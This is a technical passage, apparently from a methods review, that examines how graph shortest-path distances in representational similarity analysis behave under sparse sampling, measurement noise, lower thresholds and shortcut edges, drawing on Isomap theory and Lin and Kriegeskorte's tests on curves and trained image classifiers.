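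Vieth and colleagues compare nodes by where random walks starting from them go. This takes many routes into account, so one bad edge has less influence than it would on a single path. The resulting similarity does not estimate length, so it would replace the RGDM rather than correct it.

### Holes, rough sets and curved spaces

Bernstein and colleagues also required the manifold to be geodesically convex, a term that strengthened a common belief that Isomap fails on surfaces with holes. Trosset and Büyükbaş show that the requirement, as worded, is only that a shortest path along the manifold exists between any two points, which is true of every compact connected manifold. The condition that matters, given by Arias-Castro and Chau (2020) in *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning*, is that the curvature of these shortest paths has an upper limit.

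The usual evidence against Isomap is a Swiss roll with a rectangular strip missing from its middle. Donoho and Grimes found that Isomap enlarged the hole and warped the sheet around it. Trosset and Büyükbaş argue that the graph distances are sound, because the shortest route between points on opposite sides of the hole goes around it. No flat arrangement can reproduce all these distances exactly, so the distortion appears when Isomap produces one. This criticism does not affect an RGDM, because an RGDM does not use a flat arrangement.

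Gaps in the stimulus set are a bigger problem. If an experimenter shows no images from some range, and the resulting gap in the response patterns is wider than $u$, the shortest paths go around it as they would around a real hole in the manifold, even though the missing images might have evoked patterns that filled the gap.

The upper bound also holds for very irregular sets. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic (2017) prove in *Unconstrained and Curvature-Constrained Shortest-Path Distances and their Approximation* that for any compact set, smooth or not, the graph distance is at most $1+4\delta/u$ times the distance within the set, provided $\delta\le u/4$. So for a set such as the token embeddings that failed the tests for a smooth manifold, a dense enough sample would prevent large overestimates, but not underestimates. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic describe a spiral of infinite length that fits inside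 a disc. The distance along the spiral from its centre to any other point is infinite, but any sufficiently dense graph with a fixed limit on edge length gives a finite distance.

All these results use edge lengths measured in flat space. *Computing Fréchet Means on Unknown Submanifolds of Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) extends both sides of the bound to a manifold inside a curved space, with extra conditions that keep the edges short relative to the curvature of that space. This matters for RSA when a researcher scales all response patterns to the same length, because the patterns then lie on a sphere, where the natural distance between two of them is along an arc rather than a straight line.

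### How quickly the error shrinks

In Arias-Castro and Chau's bound, the error from gaps in the sample is proportional to $\delta/u$, and the error from corner-cutting is proportional to $u^2$. Longer edges reduce the first error and increase the second. Their sum is smallest when $u$ is proportional to the cube root of $\delta$, which gives a relative error proportional to $\delta^{2/3}$. As the sample becomes denser, the edges should therefore shrink more slowly than the gaps, so that each pattern gains neighbours.

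For $n$ patterns drawn uniformly at random from a $k$-dimensional manifold, $\delta$ is on the order of $(\log n/n)^{1/k}$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the guaranteed error takes about 3 times as many patterns on a curve, 8 times as many on a surface and about 500 times as many in six dimensions. Arias-Castro and Chau prove that reconstructing the manifold as a mesh of small flat pieces and measuring paths across it reduces the error to a rate proportional to $\delta^2$, and that no method can improve on this rate. They call their construction computationally infeasible, but discuss more practical meshes.

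The rates create a problem for thresholds set as quantiles. If $u$ is always the median distance, it settles at a fixed value as the number of stimuli grows, and the corner-cutting error never disappears. On the half circle, as evenly spread patterns become denser, the median direct distance approaches 0.89 and the graph distance between the ends approaches 3.04 rather than 3.14. On a tightly rolled sheet, the median could exceed the gap between turns, and more stimuli would only add shortcuts. Someone who wants manifold distances should lower the quantile as the stimulus set grows, as long as the graph stays connected.

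### Counting steps instead of adding lengths

The results so far concern graphs whose edge weights are distances. If all edges count the same, the rule for choosing them becomes much more important. Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012), in *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*, studied graphs that connect each point to its own $k$ nearest neighbours. They proved that the number of steps on the shortest path, multiplied by a suitable constant, converges to the smallest value of

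$$\int p(x)^{1/d}\,ds$$

over all paths between the two points. Here $p$ is the density of the sample, $d$ is the dimension of the space and $ds$ is a small piece of the path. An accurate distance would leave out the factor $p^{1/d}$ and add up only the lengths of the pieces.

The factor arises because the $k$ nearest neighbours are closer where points are crowded, so each step is shorter. Suppose a square region of a flat sheet holds points 16 times as densely as its surroundings. In two dimensions, steps inside the square are then $\sqrt{16}=4$ times shorter than steps outside. If the square has sides of length 1 and travelling that distance outside it takes $n$ steps, a path from the middle of one side to the middle of the opposite side takes $4n$ steps straight across but only $2n$ round the edge. The path with the fewest steps goes round, although it is twice as long.

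Alamgir and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect with 2,000 points in a plane, most of them in two dense squares, and $k=10$. Isomap stretched the squares and compressed the sparse area around them until the points were spread almost evenly. The distortion is small if the density is nearly uniform or the dimension is high. In eight dimensions, a 16-fold difference in density changes the number of steps by a factor of only 1.4. The distortion disappears in the limit if the edges are weighted by their Euclidean lengths.

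In an experiment, the density depends partly on which stimuli the researcher chose. A set with many faces and few tools may sample the part of the response space that contains faces more densely, and counting steps between nearest neighbours would then exaggerate distances among faces. In *Density estimation from unweighted k-nearest neighbor graphs*, von Luxburg and Alamgir prove that the density can in principle be estimated from the graph's edges alone, without knowing the points or any distances. Such an estimate could be used to correct the lengths of the steps, but it too relies on a large sample.

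The binary variant of the RGDM avoids this distortion because it applies one distance threshold to all pairs. A step can therefore cover the same distance in crowded and sparse regions, and Alamgir and von Luxburg state that the shortest paths do not depend on the density in the limit. A researcher who instead connects each stimulus to its nearest neighbours, perhaps to avoid isolated stimuli, should keep the distances as weights. Saidi and colleagues note that theorists usually assume a distance threshold while practitioners more often use nearest neighbours, and their own theorems and experiments follow this pattern.

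Even with a common limit, step counts are a coarse measure of distance in a small sample. On the half circle with a limit of 1, pairs 30 or 60 degrees apart are one step apart, pairs 90 or 120 degrees apart are two steps apart, and pairs 150 or 180 degrees apart are three steps apart, so six manifold distances are reduced to three values.

Rank weights bias shortest paths in a different way, towards many small steps on a surface, as do any weights that grow faster than distance. Alamgir and von Luxburg expected the choice between a distance limit and nearest neighbours to matter little for such weights, because the shortest paths would rarely use the long edges, but they could not prove this.

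### What the theorems can show for 62 images

Convergence theorems usually assume a growing number of patterns drawn at random from the whole manifold. The two-sided bound depends on the largest gap and does not require random sampling. A researcher who spaces stimuli evenly will leave smaller gaps than a random draw of the same size, so hand-picking stimuli is harmless if they cover the manifold well.

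For stimuli that vary in one property, 62 can be enough. If 62 patterns are evenly spaced along the half circle, the bound guarantees an error of at most about 10 per cent, and joining immediate neighbours gives an actual error of about 0.01 per cent. With a second property, the guarantee becomes almost useless. If 64 patterns form an even eight-by-eight grid on a square sheet bent into half a cylinder of radius 1, the smallest tolerance that meets the conditions is about 63 per cent, and it requires edges almost as long as the cylinder's diameter. Photographs of faces, animals and buildings differ in many more than two ways. Trosset and Büyükbaş describe dense sampling as "something that is rarely possible in practice".

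The researcher also cannot check the conditions from the 62 response patterns, because the size of the largest gap depends on patterns that the experiment never evoked, and the tightest bend or narrowest fold may lie inside such a gap. A partial check is to remove half of the stimuli, rebuild the graph with the same $u$ in response units rather than as a quantile, and compare the graph distances among the remaining stimuli before and after. Large changes mean the smaller set is too sparse, and cast doubt on the full set as well. Small changes are weaker evidence, because both graphs may contain the same shortcut.

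Sparse sampling also affects comparisons between systems. Suppose the seven patterns lie on the half circle in one network and in a straight row in another, with the same distances along the manifold, so that their intrinsic geometry is identical. If edges join patterns up to three places apart, the graph distance between the ends is 2.83 in the first network and 3.14 in the second. The RGDMs differ by 10 per cent on that pair only because one curve bends. With so few stimuli, a difference between two RGDMs can still come from the extrinsic geometry that graph distances are supposed to remove.

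## Off-manifold noise and edges of zero weight

The convergence theorems assume that every response pattern lies exactly on the representation manifold. Brain recordings violate this assumption because measurement error moves each pattern in every direction of the response space, most of which lead off the manifold. If the manifold is a curve in a space of 100 channels, only one direction at each point runs along it, so about 99 per cent of the noise variance is off-manifold noise.

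### How noise lengthens a path

Since independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $n$ channels adds $2n\sigma^2$ on average to every squared distance, a true distance $d$ measures about

$$\sqrt{d^2+2n\sigma^2}.$$

With $n=100$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the term $2n\sigma^2$ is 0.5. A true distance of 1 then measures about 1.22, which is 22 per cent too long. A true distance of 0.1 measures about 0.71, which is about seven times the true value.

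Suppose eleven patterns lie in a straight row, 0.1 apart, so that the two ends are 1 apart. Without noise, every direct route between the ends has length 1, however many steps it takes. With noise, $m$ equal steps over a straight distance $L$ have a total measured length of $\sqrt{L^2+2n\sigma^2m^2}$. This is 1.22 for one step, 1.73 for two and 7.1 for ten. The shortest path is then usually the one with the fewest edges, and on a curved manifold those edges are long and cut across the curve. If $u$ excludes the long edges, the path must consist of many small steps, and its length is mostly noise.

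Noise can also change which of a pattern's neighbours appears closest. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) derive the variance of the measured squared distance, $8\sigma^2(n\sigma^2+d^2)$. In the example, a neighbour at a true distance of 0.1 has an average measured squared distance of 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.07. For a neighbour at a true distance of 0.2, the average is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.08. A single measurement is therefore weak evidence of which neighbour is closer.

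Damrich and colleagues also prove that if the number of channels grows while the true distances stay the same, the ratio between any two measured distances approaches 1. This applies when the extra channels carry only noise. If each added neuron also responds to the stimuli, the true squared distances grow along with the noise, and recording more neurons need not push the ratio closer to 1.

Ordinary RSA avoids much of this problem. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) notes that the bias can be the same for every pair of stimuli, in which case it does not affect a correlation between two tables of squared distances. It would still affect a correlation between path lengths, because a ten-edge path includes the bias ten times and a one-edge path includes it once.

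Lin and Kriegeskorte use ranks as edge weights, which removes a constant excess because adding the same number to every squared distance does not change their order. Ranks do not remove the scatter, and they do not remove the excess if some stimuli have noisier patterns than others. The excess for a pair is then $n(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$, so a stimulus with few repetitions appears far from all the others, and shortest paths tend not to pass through it.

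Differences in noise between people cause a similar problem. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) notes that measurement noise can differ considerably between brain regions and between individuals, which makes their distances harder to compare. If a second person has the same true patterns as in the example but twice the noise, the ten-step path has a length of 14.2 instead of 7.1.

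### Zero-weight edges as a correction

Lin and Kriegeskorte justify zero-weight edges as a correction for this noise, which can separate the measured patterns of stimuli even when their positions on the manifold do not differ significantly. In the example, two measurements of the same pattern are about 0.71 apart, so $l$ would have to be about 0.71.

This gives the right answer for two identical patterns but overcorrects for other pairs, because noise adds to the squared distance, whereas the transform subtracts $l$ from the distance itself. Ignoring the division by $u-l$, which affects all edges equally, a true distance of 0.1 becomes 0.714 − 0.707, or 0.007, and a true distance of 1 becomes 0.52. Ten steps of 0.1 now add up to 0.07. The ten-step route was almost six times as long as the direct one before the correction, and is about a seventh as long after it.

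Subtracting 0.5 from each squared distance and then taking the square root would recover 0.1 and 1, apart from the scatter. This requires an estimate of the noise, which cross-validation can provide.

### How chains of close stimuli collapse

In the L-shaped example with five stimuli, neighbouring patterns are 1 apart. With $l=1$ and $u=1.5$, all four edges between neighbours have weight zero. A path through all five points then has length zero, so every entry of the RGDM is zero, including the one for the two ends, A and E, whose direct distance of 2.83 is the largest in the set.

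The difficulty arises because two stimuli can each be indistinguishable from a third but distinguishable from each other. An experiment may fail to distinguish stripes whose orientations differ by 3 degrees, yet easily distinguish vertical from horizontal stripes, which are thirty such steps apart. Setting the distance to zero is defensible for any one 3-degree pair, but the steps then add up to a distance of zero between vertical and horizontal.

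Edges longer than $l$ also become too cheap. If a path has $m$ edges, all longer than $l$ and shorter than $u$, and a total length of $L$, its cost in the RGDM is

$$\frac{L-ml}{u-l}.$$

Each edge is thus shortened by $l$, so a path with many edges is shortened by a large total. Suppose two stimuli are connected by a direct edge of length 1.4 and a detour of three edges, each 0.6 long. Without a lower threshold, the direct edge is shorter than the detour, which has a length of 1.8. At $l=0.2$ both routes have a length of 1.2, above that the detour is shorter, and at $l=0.6$ the detour has a length of zero.

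Every distance in the table becomes zero once $l$ reaches the length of the longest edge in the minimum spanning tree. For 62 patterns spaced evenly along a curve, setting $l$ at the fourth percentile makes every distance zero. In the example of 31 faces and 31 places, no zero-weight edge joins the two clusters until $l$ exceeds the 49th percentile. The same quantile can therefore set every distance in one representation to zero while preserving the main division in another.

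More stimuli make the problem worse if $l$ stays fixed in response units. As the sample becomes denser, more gaps shrink below $l$, until all the distances within each connected piece are zero. At $l=0$, by contrast, denser sampling improves the estimate. Lin and Kriegeskorte use this collapse to explain why the accuracy of RGDMs in identifying network layers fell steeply as $l$ grew.

Zero-weight edges do little harm if the stimuli form tight groups with wide gaps between them, such as several photographs of each of a few objects. The zeros then merge the photographs of each object, which may be what the researcher wants. For stimuli that vary continuously, it is safer to compute all graph distances with $l=0$ and only then set to zero the entries for pairs that are indistinguishable in the data, so that the zeros cannot combine into longer paths.

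### Shortcuts created by noise

Noise can also add edges between distant parts of a manifold. Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, showed this with Isomap's own 1,000-point Swiss roll. With a limit of 5 on edge length, Isomap unrolled the clean data correctly. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 per cent of the shortest side of the box enclosing the data, Isomap with the same limit produced a sheet with large folds. Noise of 1 per cent also caused failures, although they did not study these systematically.

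Balasubramanian and Schwartz argued that choosing a limit that is neither too large nor too small requires knowing the manifold's overall shape, which Isomap is supposed to discover.

In their reply, Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford said that a limit of 5 was too large for the noisy data. The noise was about 7.5 per cent of the gap between turns, and a limit between 4.3 and 4.6 unrolled the same roll. They also proposed a way to choose the limit without knowing the shape. For each candidate limit, the researcher measures how badly a flat arrangement reproduces the graph distances and how many points fall outside the largest connected piece. On the noisy roll, the flat arrangement left 25 per cent of the variance in graph distances unexplained at a limit of 5, but at most 1 per cent at limits between 3.5 and 4.6. On the clean roll, the usable range extended to 6.2.

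The reply answers the objection for a Swiss roll, which can be unrolled without distortion, but it is less helpful for neural data. No flat arrangement can exactly reproduce the distances along a ring, a sphere or a torus, so a poor fit for these shapes need not indicate shortcuts. The method also depends on having many points. Tenenbaum and colleagues reported that it tolerated noise of up to about 12 per cent of the gap with 1,000 points and 20 per cent with 2,000. With 62 stimuli, it would presumably tolerate much less.

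They also gave a rule for bounded noise, which lowers the largest safe edge length by $2c$ if noise never moves a pattern by more than $c$. With $n=100$ channels and $\sigma=0.05$, noise typically moves a pattern by $\sigma\sqrt n=0.5$. The rule would then lower the limit by about 1, which leaves no safe limit if the turns of the manifold are less than 1 apart. The rule covers the worst case, in which noise pushes two patterns straight towards each other, but in 100 dimensions two noise vectors are usually almost at right angles.

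Extra noisy channels still make shortcuts more likely. For example, a pattern might have one neighbour 0.1 away along the manifold and another 0.3 away across a gap, at right angles to the first. With noise of 0.05 in only two channels, the neighbour across the gap appears closer about 3 per cent of the time. Adding 98 channels that carry only noise raises this to about 20 per cent. There are usually many patterns across a gap, so even a small probability for each can produce shortcuts.

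Damrich and colleagues describe how, with two channels, noise can move points into the middle of a ring and fill the hole. With 50 channels, the middle stays empty, but all distances become so similar that the hole no longer stands out. The effect of noise also depends heavily on how many channels carry signal. Tenenbaum and colleagues reliably recovered the right structure from Isomap's original face images with noise as high as 70 per cent of each pixel's own standard deviation. In those images, the variation in the faces spreads over many pixels.

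### Cross-validated distances

Cross-validation removes the average excess before the graph is built. The researcher divides the repetitions of the experiment into two halves, A and B, and averages the patterns within each. For stimuli with patterns $x$ and $y$, the estimate is

$$\hat d^{\,2}=(x_A-y_A)^\top(x_B-y_B).$$

An ordinary squared distance multiplies each error by itself, which always gives a positive result. The estimate used here multiplies each error in one half of the data by an independent error in the other half, and these products average to zero. For two identical patterns, the estimates scatter symmetrically around zero, so about half are negative. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) makes the general point that estimators of this kind can be unbiased only if they can take negative values.

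Negative estimates do not work as edge weights, because a path could cross a negative edge back and forth, getting shorter each time, and there would be no shortest path. The estimates are also squared distances, which should not be summed along a path. Ten steps of 0.1 in a straight line cover a squared distance of 1, but the squares of the steps add up to only 0.1. The researcher must therefore set negative estimates to zero and take square roots, and both operations bring back some bias.

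The following table gives the average total edge weight of two routes along the row of eleven patterns under different treatments of the noise. For the cross-validated estimate, the 0.05 is the noise left after averaging both halves.

| Edge weights | Ten steps of 0.1 | One step of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True distances | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Measured distances | 7.14 | 1.22 |
| Measured distances minus $l=0.707$ | 0.07 | 0.52 |
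| Cross-validated, negatives set to zero | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Cross-validation is far better here than the raw distances or the lower threshold. But when the true distance is 0.1, about 46 per cent of the estimates are negative and are set to zero, so zero-weight edges return even at $l=0$. If many stimuli lie this close together, a shortest-path algorithm will find chains of these edges, and the graph distances can collapse again.

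The estimate is much more reliable for stimuli that are further apart. At a true distance of 0.45, it is positive about 95 per cent of the time. This makes it hard to choose the spacing of stimuli in an experiment, because accurate graph distances require close spacing but noisy measurements require wide spacing. More repetitions help, but slowly. In the example, reducing the excess from 0.5 to 0.01, the size of a true squared step, would take 50 times as many repetitions.

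Cross-validation also increases the variance. According to *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, dividing the data into $M$ parts multiplies the variance by $M/(M-1)$, so it doubles with two parts and rises by 11 per cent with ten.

In *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, Caplette and Lippé (2026) reduce the scatter with a different formula. They show that the usual estimate equals the average squared distance between different stimuli in different halves, minus the average squared distance between repetitions of the same stimulus. They then include the squared distances between different stimuli within each half in the first average. In the example, this lowers the standard deviation for identical patterns from 0.10 to 0.087.

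The new estimate was slightly more reliable across sessions in recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, and more accurate in simulations. It requires assigning repetitions to the two halves at random, so that errors for different stimuli in the same half are unrelated. The estimate can still be negative, so it reduces false zeros but does not eliminate them.

### Removing suspect edges

Cross-validation corrects the lengths of edges, but an edge across a fold can have the right length and still be a shortcut. Pruning methods try to find and delete such edges. Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, use the same curvature score that EmbedOR later used to lengthen edges. Their method, ORC-ManL, first temporarily removes every edge with a low score. It then measures the shortest path between the ends of each removed edge in the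 remaining graph. If that path is long, the edge was probably a shortcut, and the method deletes it permanently. Otherwise, it restores the edge.

Saidi and colleagues tested the method on noisy curves in two dimensions and surfaces in three. Across five kinds of surface, it removed 89 to 100 per cent of the shortcuts and essentially none of the good edges. Using curvature alone removed at least as many shortcuts on every surface, but also 13 to 18 per cent of the good edges. Deleting the longest edges removed only 27 to 89 per cent of the shortcuts and up to 35 per cent of the good edges, even though the researchers had tuned the length threshold separately for each surface. *Sobolev–Ricci Curvature* (2026) likewise found that length alone does not reliably separate shortcuts from good edges. It reports better results with a new curvature score than with the Ollivier-Ricci score when each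 is used alone.

These results may not carry over to a small RSA experiment. With the settings that Saidi and colleagues used, the method deletes a suspect edge only if the alternative path is at least about 13 times as long as the largest permitted edge. Any alternative path that exists must therefore have at least 14 edges, which is a lot in a graph of 62 stimuli. A worse problem is that the method can delete every edge in a sparse graph. In the ring made by joining seven patterns on the half circle and adding one shortcut between the ends, every edge has the lowest possible score. The method would temporarily remove all seven edges, find no remaining path between any two patterns, and delete them all.

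The theory also covers only small noise. Its main results concern the limit as the noise shrinks to zero, and they require every pattern's distance from the manifold to be less than a third of the branch separation. In the 100-channel example, the typical displacement is 0.5, so the turns would have to be more than 1.5 apart.

Saidi and colleagues applied the method to images of handwritten digits, where it removed 15 per cent of the edges between images of different digits and 8 per cent of those between images of the same digit. They caution that an edge between two different digits is not necessarily a shortcut, so these figures do not measure accuracy.

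### Averaging over many paths

Damrich and colleagues tested two distances that take into account all the routes between two stimuli instead of only the shortest. Both are based on a random walk that moves from each node to any of its neighbours with equal probability.

The diffusion distance compares where two walks are likely to be after $t$ steps. Let $P^t_{ik}$ be the probability that a walk from node $i$ is at node $k$ after $t$ steps, let $g_k$ be the number of edges at node $k$, and let $V$ be the sum of these numbers over all nodes. The distance is

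$$D_t(i,j)=\sqrt{V\sum_k\frac{(P^t_{ik}-P^t_{jk})^2}{g_k}}.$$

If many routes connect two nodes, walks that start at either one soon spread over the same part of the graph, and the distance between the nodes is small. A single stray edge carries little of the probability, so it has a limited effect on the distance.

Effective resistance treats every edge as a one-ohm resistor and measures the resistance between two nodes. It also equals the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from one node to the other and back, divided by $V$. Suppose two nodes are connected by ten separate routes of ten edges each. Each route has a resistance of 10 ohms, and all ten together have 1 ohm. Adding a shortcut edge directly between the nodes halves the resistance to 0.5 ohms, but reduces the shortest path from ten edges to one.

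In large graphs, the plain effective resistance between two nodes depends almost entirely on how many edges each node has. Damrich and colleagues therefore use a corrected version that subtracts these local terms. They prove that this version equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared diffusion distances over all but the shortest times. The researcher therefore does not have to choose $t$, but still has to choose the number of neighbours.

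Their benchmark used five shapes: a circle, two linked circles, a pair of eyeglasses, a sphere and a torus. They sampled 1,000 points from each, placed them in a space of up to 50 dimensions and added Gaussian noise to every coordinate. They then computed persistent homology from the ordinary distance and twelve alternatives. The score was the difference in persistence between the weakest true loop or void and the strongest false one, divided by the persistence of the weakest true one. A score near 1 means the true features stand out clearly, and 0 means they do not.

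On a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, the score for direct distances fell to zero at a noise level of about 0.2 per coordinate. Shortest-path distances did only modestly better. Diffusion distance and effective resistance gave nearly perfect scores up to a noise level of about 0.3, where two noisy copies of the same point are about 3 apart, more than the circle's diameter of 2.

Damrich and colleagues suggest that shortest paths failed because a single edge across the circle can destroy the loop. In a separate demonstration that supports this explanation, they added ten random edges to the graph of a noisy circle in two dimensions. These edges severely distorted the shortest-path distances but had little effect on effective resistance.

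On the torus, effective resistance did no better than direct distance and diffusion distance did poorly, although both methods improved with denser sampling. Both also failed when there were too many dimensions, but they could handle more than ten times as many as direct distance. Damrich and colleagues reported results for each method at its best settings, which could exaggerate performance, but in a separate check, effective resistance and diffusion distance worked well across a wide range of settings.

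They also analysed six sets of single-cell gene-activity measurements that biologists already knew should contain cycles. Diffusion distance and effective resistance outscored the competing methods on all six. For the malaria parasite, which has two known cycles, both measures scored above 0.9, while the usual correlation distance failed to identify the cycles.

These tests measure whether a distance reveals loops and voids, not how well it estimates lengths along a manifold. Even without noise, the effective resistance between points a quarter of the way round a large ring is three quarters of that between opposite points, while the manifold distance is half. On a two-dimensional sheet, resistance grows only with the logarithm of the distance. The corrected version can also be zero for two different nodes, such as the ends of a three-node chain, and it can violate the triangle inequality.

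A table of effective resistances could still replace the RGDM for comparing two systems if the researcher treats both systems the same way and wants to know how their stimuli connect rather than how far apart they are. It is uncertain whether this works with few stimuli, because every sample in the benchmark had at least 1,000 points. Damrich and colleagues connected each point to its 15 or 100 nearest neighbours in most of their tests. In an experiment with 62 images, 15 neighbours are about a quarter of the set, so many of the edges would join stimuli that are not close.

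## Tests on simulated shapes and trained networks

Lin and Kriegeskorte checked their method directly by testing it on artificial curves with a known shape and on network layers whose identity they knew. An earlier study of classifiers used graph distances to count the holes in a data set as it passed through the layers, but a later study disputes what those counts mean.

### Four figure eights

Lin and Kriegeskorte sampled 40 stimuli from each of four closed curves. The strands of the "flat 8" meet in the middle, which gives the curve two holes. The "untangled flat 8" looks almost the same, but a small displacement keeps the strands apart, so the curve has only one hole. The other two curves are bent versions of these.

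For each curve they computed an RDM, an RGTM and an RGDM, with $l=0$ and $u=0.075$, and then mapped the four curves by how similar their matrices were. The RDMs mainly separated the flat curves from the bent ones. The RGTMs reflected the bending and the crossing, and the RGDMs responded most strongly to the crossing.

The displacement hardly affects the RDM because moving every pattern by at most $c$ changes direct distances by at most $2c$. Graph distances have no such limit. Suppose the 40 patterns are evenly spaced, edges join successive patterns, and one pattern on each strand lies at the middle of the eight. If the strands are apart, the graph is a ring, and these two patterns are 20 steps from each other. If the strands meet, the distance between the two patterns is zero, and any other path can switch strands there. The crossing shortens 271 of the 780 graph distances and lowers their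 average by a quarter. Bending has much less effect because the edges are all short, and a gentle bend barely changes their length.

The result depends on a suitable value of $u$. If 0.075 is a quantile, as in Lin and Kriegeskorte's other analyses, about 58 of the 780 pairs get an edge, and a closed ring of 40 patterns needs 40 of those edges. If $u$ were larger than the gap between the strands of the untangled curve, an edge would bridge the gap and the RGDM would look much like that of the crossing curve. Lin and Kriegeskorte sampled idealized curves and knew where the strands met, but with 40 noisy patterns and an unknown curve, it would be hard to tell a crossing from a near miss.

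Brown and Farivar object that the method does not compute a true topological descriptor, such as the record of loops and voids that persistent homology produces. A researcher can tell from two RGDMs that the curves differ, but not how many loops each one has. Lengthening one half of the figure eight would also change its RGDM without changing its topology.

### Identifying the layers of a network

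The test on trained networks used All-CNN-C, an image classifier made of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Lin and Kriegeskorte trained ten copies from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten categories. They then showed each copy the 62 images from their fMRI analysis. They treated each copy in turn as the unknown network and matched each of its layers to the closest layer average from the other nine.

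They describe All-CNN-C as a nine-layer network and list nine sets of filters, but give ten layers of interest in the caption to their results. Lin (2024), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, gives the same two numbers without reconciling them. Each choice of thresholds leads to 90 identifications if there are nine layers and 100 if there are ten. Guessing would get 11 per cent of them right with nine layers and 10 per cent with ten.

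Lin and Kriegeskorte compared five groups of ten randomly chosen pairs of RGTM thresholds. Geometry-sensitive pairs have a low $l$ and a high $u$, which keeps the RGTM close to the RDM, and topology-sensitive pairs have $l$ and $u$ close together. The other three groups have two low thresholds, two high thresholds, or intermediate values.

Gaussian noise of increasing strength was added to the dissimilarities. The geometry-sensitive and topology-sensitive RGTMs did not differ significantly in accuracy when the noise had a standard deviation below 0.2, but the geometry-sensitive ones were more accurate at 0.2 and above. RGTMs with two low thresholds could be significantly less accurate than the geometry-sensitive or intermediate ones.

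A likely reason is that when $l$ and $u$ are close together, a small error can move an entry from 0 to 1, whereas the same error changes an RDM entry only slightly. *Open review of Lin & Kriegeskorte* (2023), a public commentary on the preprint, points out that the result is the opposite of what the introduction suggests, since robustness to noise was one of the reasons for compressing small distances. The abstract of the published article still describes topology-sensitive descriptions as robust to noise, but in this test they are robust only to weak noise.

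The noise in the test also differs from noise in a recording. In a recording, an error in one stimulus's response pattern affects all 61 of its distances and, on average, makes them longer. Noise added to the dissimilarities does not have this structure, so the test provides little evidence about off-manifold noise. In a supplementary analysis, Lin and Kriegeskorte instead varied the rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training. This changes the networks, but their responses are still measured without noise.

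### What the layer test found for graph distances

Most of these comparisons concern RGTMs, and the evidence on RGDMs is thinner.

| | RGTMs | RGDMs |
|---|---|---|
| Figure eights | reflect bending and crossing | reflect mainly crossing |
| Effect of thresholds on layer accuracy | best thresholds shift towards the RDM as noise grows | accuracy falls as $l$ grows and depends little on $u$ |
| Significance tests between groups of thresholds | yes | none reported |
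| Advantage over RDMs in identifying layers | none found | no test reported |

The RGDMs became less accurate as $l$ grew because chains of zero-weight edges collapsed more of the distances. Lin and Kriegeskorte explain the weak effect of $u$ by noting that a path between distant stimuli can have a similar total length whether it consists of a few long steps, when $u$ is high, or many short ones, when $u$ is low.

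Their use of ranks as edge weights suggests another reason. Suppose $l$ is zero and the distance between two stimuli ranks 1,500th among the 1,891 pairs. The direct edge between them has a weight of 1,500, but a path through a third stimulus, with edges ranked 400th and 600th, has a total weight of 1,000. The shortest path then avoids the direct edge even if $u$ is high enough to include it. If this happens for most long edges, raising $u$ only divides all the graph distances by a larger number, which does not change which layer is closest. Very low values of $u$, however, can leave some pairs without any path, and the published methods do not specify how the comparison handles the resulting infinite distances.

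The size of these effects is uncertain because Lin and Kriegeskorte show the results for individual threshold pairs as percentiles, which rank the settings but don't show how many percentage points separate them. *Open review of Lin & Kriegeskorte* raises this problem with the corresponding chart for brain regions, where large differences in colour went with small differences in accuracy.

Lin and Kriegeskorte also mapped all the layers of all ten copies by similarity. Several layers clustered together with RDMs, but the layers formed a smoother progression from early to late with RGTMs and RGDMs. This is the most favourable result for graph distances in trained networks, but the comparison is uneven. The RGTM and RGDM maps used the thresholds that had identified layers most accurately, while the RDM had no thresholds to tune.

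### The reviewer's wider objections

The reviewer found the figure eights convincing but did not find the brain and network data compelling as evidence for topology. Photographs of many kinds of object may not produce the simple, low-dimensional structure the method is designed to detect. The reviewer suggested that a better test would be the head-direction circuit, a group of neurons that track which way an animal is facing. Theory predicts that this circuit's responses form a ring, so researchers would know which stimuli should be neighbours.

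Identification accuracy may also hide differences between geometry and topology, because it reduces each matrix to a right or wrong answer. *Open review of Lin & Kriegeskorte* proposes looking at the similarities between all pairs of regions or layers instead. It also questions resampling stimuli along with subjects, and asks whether differences would be clearer if the analysis generalized only to new subjects. Resampling stimuli adds variation that can make a real difference harder to detect, but without it the conclusion would apply only to the 62 images used.

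Another concern was that users would adjust the thresholds until the results looked good. In the published article, Lin and Kriegeskorte advise against this and name head direction as a promising application. They also accept the main criticism. They found no evidence that focusing on topology improves model selection, and they advise that studies comparing predicted geometries can keep using RDMs. Their remaining argument is that RGTMs matched RDMs at weak noise despite containing less information. This suggests that much of the variation among very small and very large distances is unnecessary for telling layers apart.

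### Counting holes from layer to layer

In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) used graph distances to study how classifiers change the shape of their data. They measured shape with Betti numbers, which count the connected pieces ($\beta_0$), loops ($\beta_1$) and enclosed voids ($\beta_2$) of a set. For example, a hollow sphere has one piece, no loops and one void.

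They built three data sets with known Betti numbers. Each contains two classes, intertwined so that no flat boundary can separate them.

| Data set | Shape of the class followed | $\beta_0,\beta_1,\beta_2$ | Neighbours per point | Points analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-I | nine discs filling the holes of a larger disc | 9, 0, 0 | 14 | 2,600 |
| D-II | nine solid rings, each linked with a ring of the other class | 9, 9, 0 | 35 | 11,250 |
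| D-III | nine spheres, each enclosing a ball and enclosed by a larger sphere | 9, 0, 9 | 35 | 9,450 |

The tests used at least 30 trained networks, each with four to ten layers, for each combination of data set and architecture. Every network classified its training data perfectly and misclassified about 0.01 per cent of new points.

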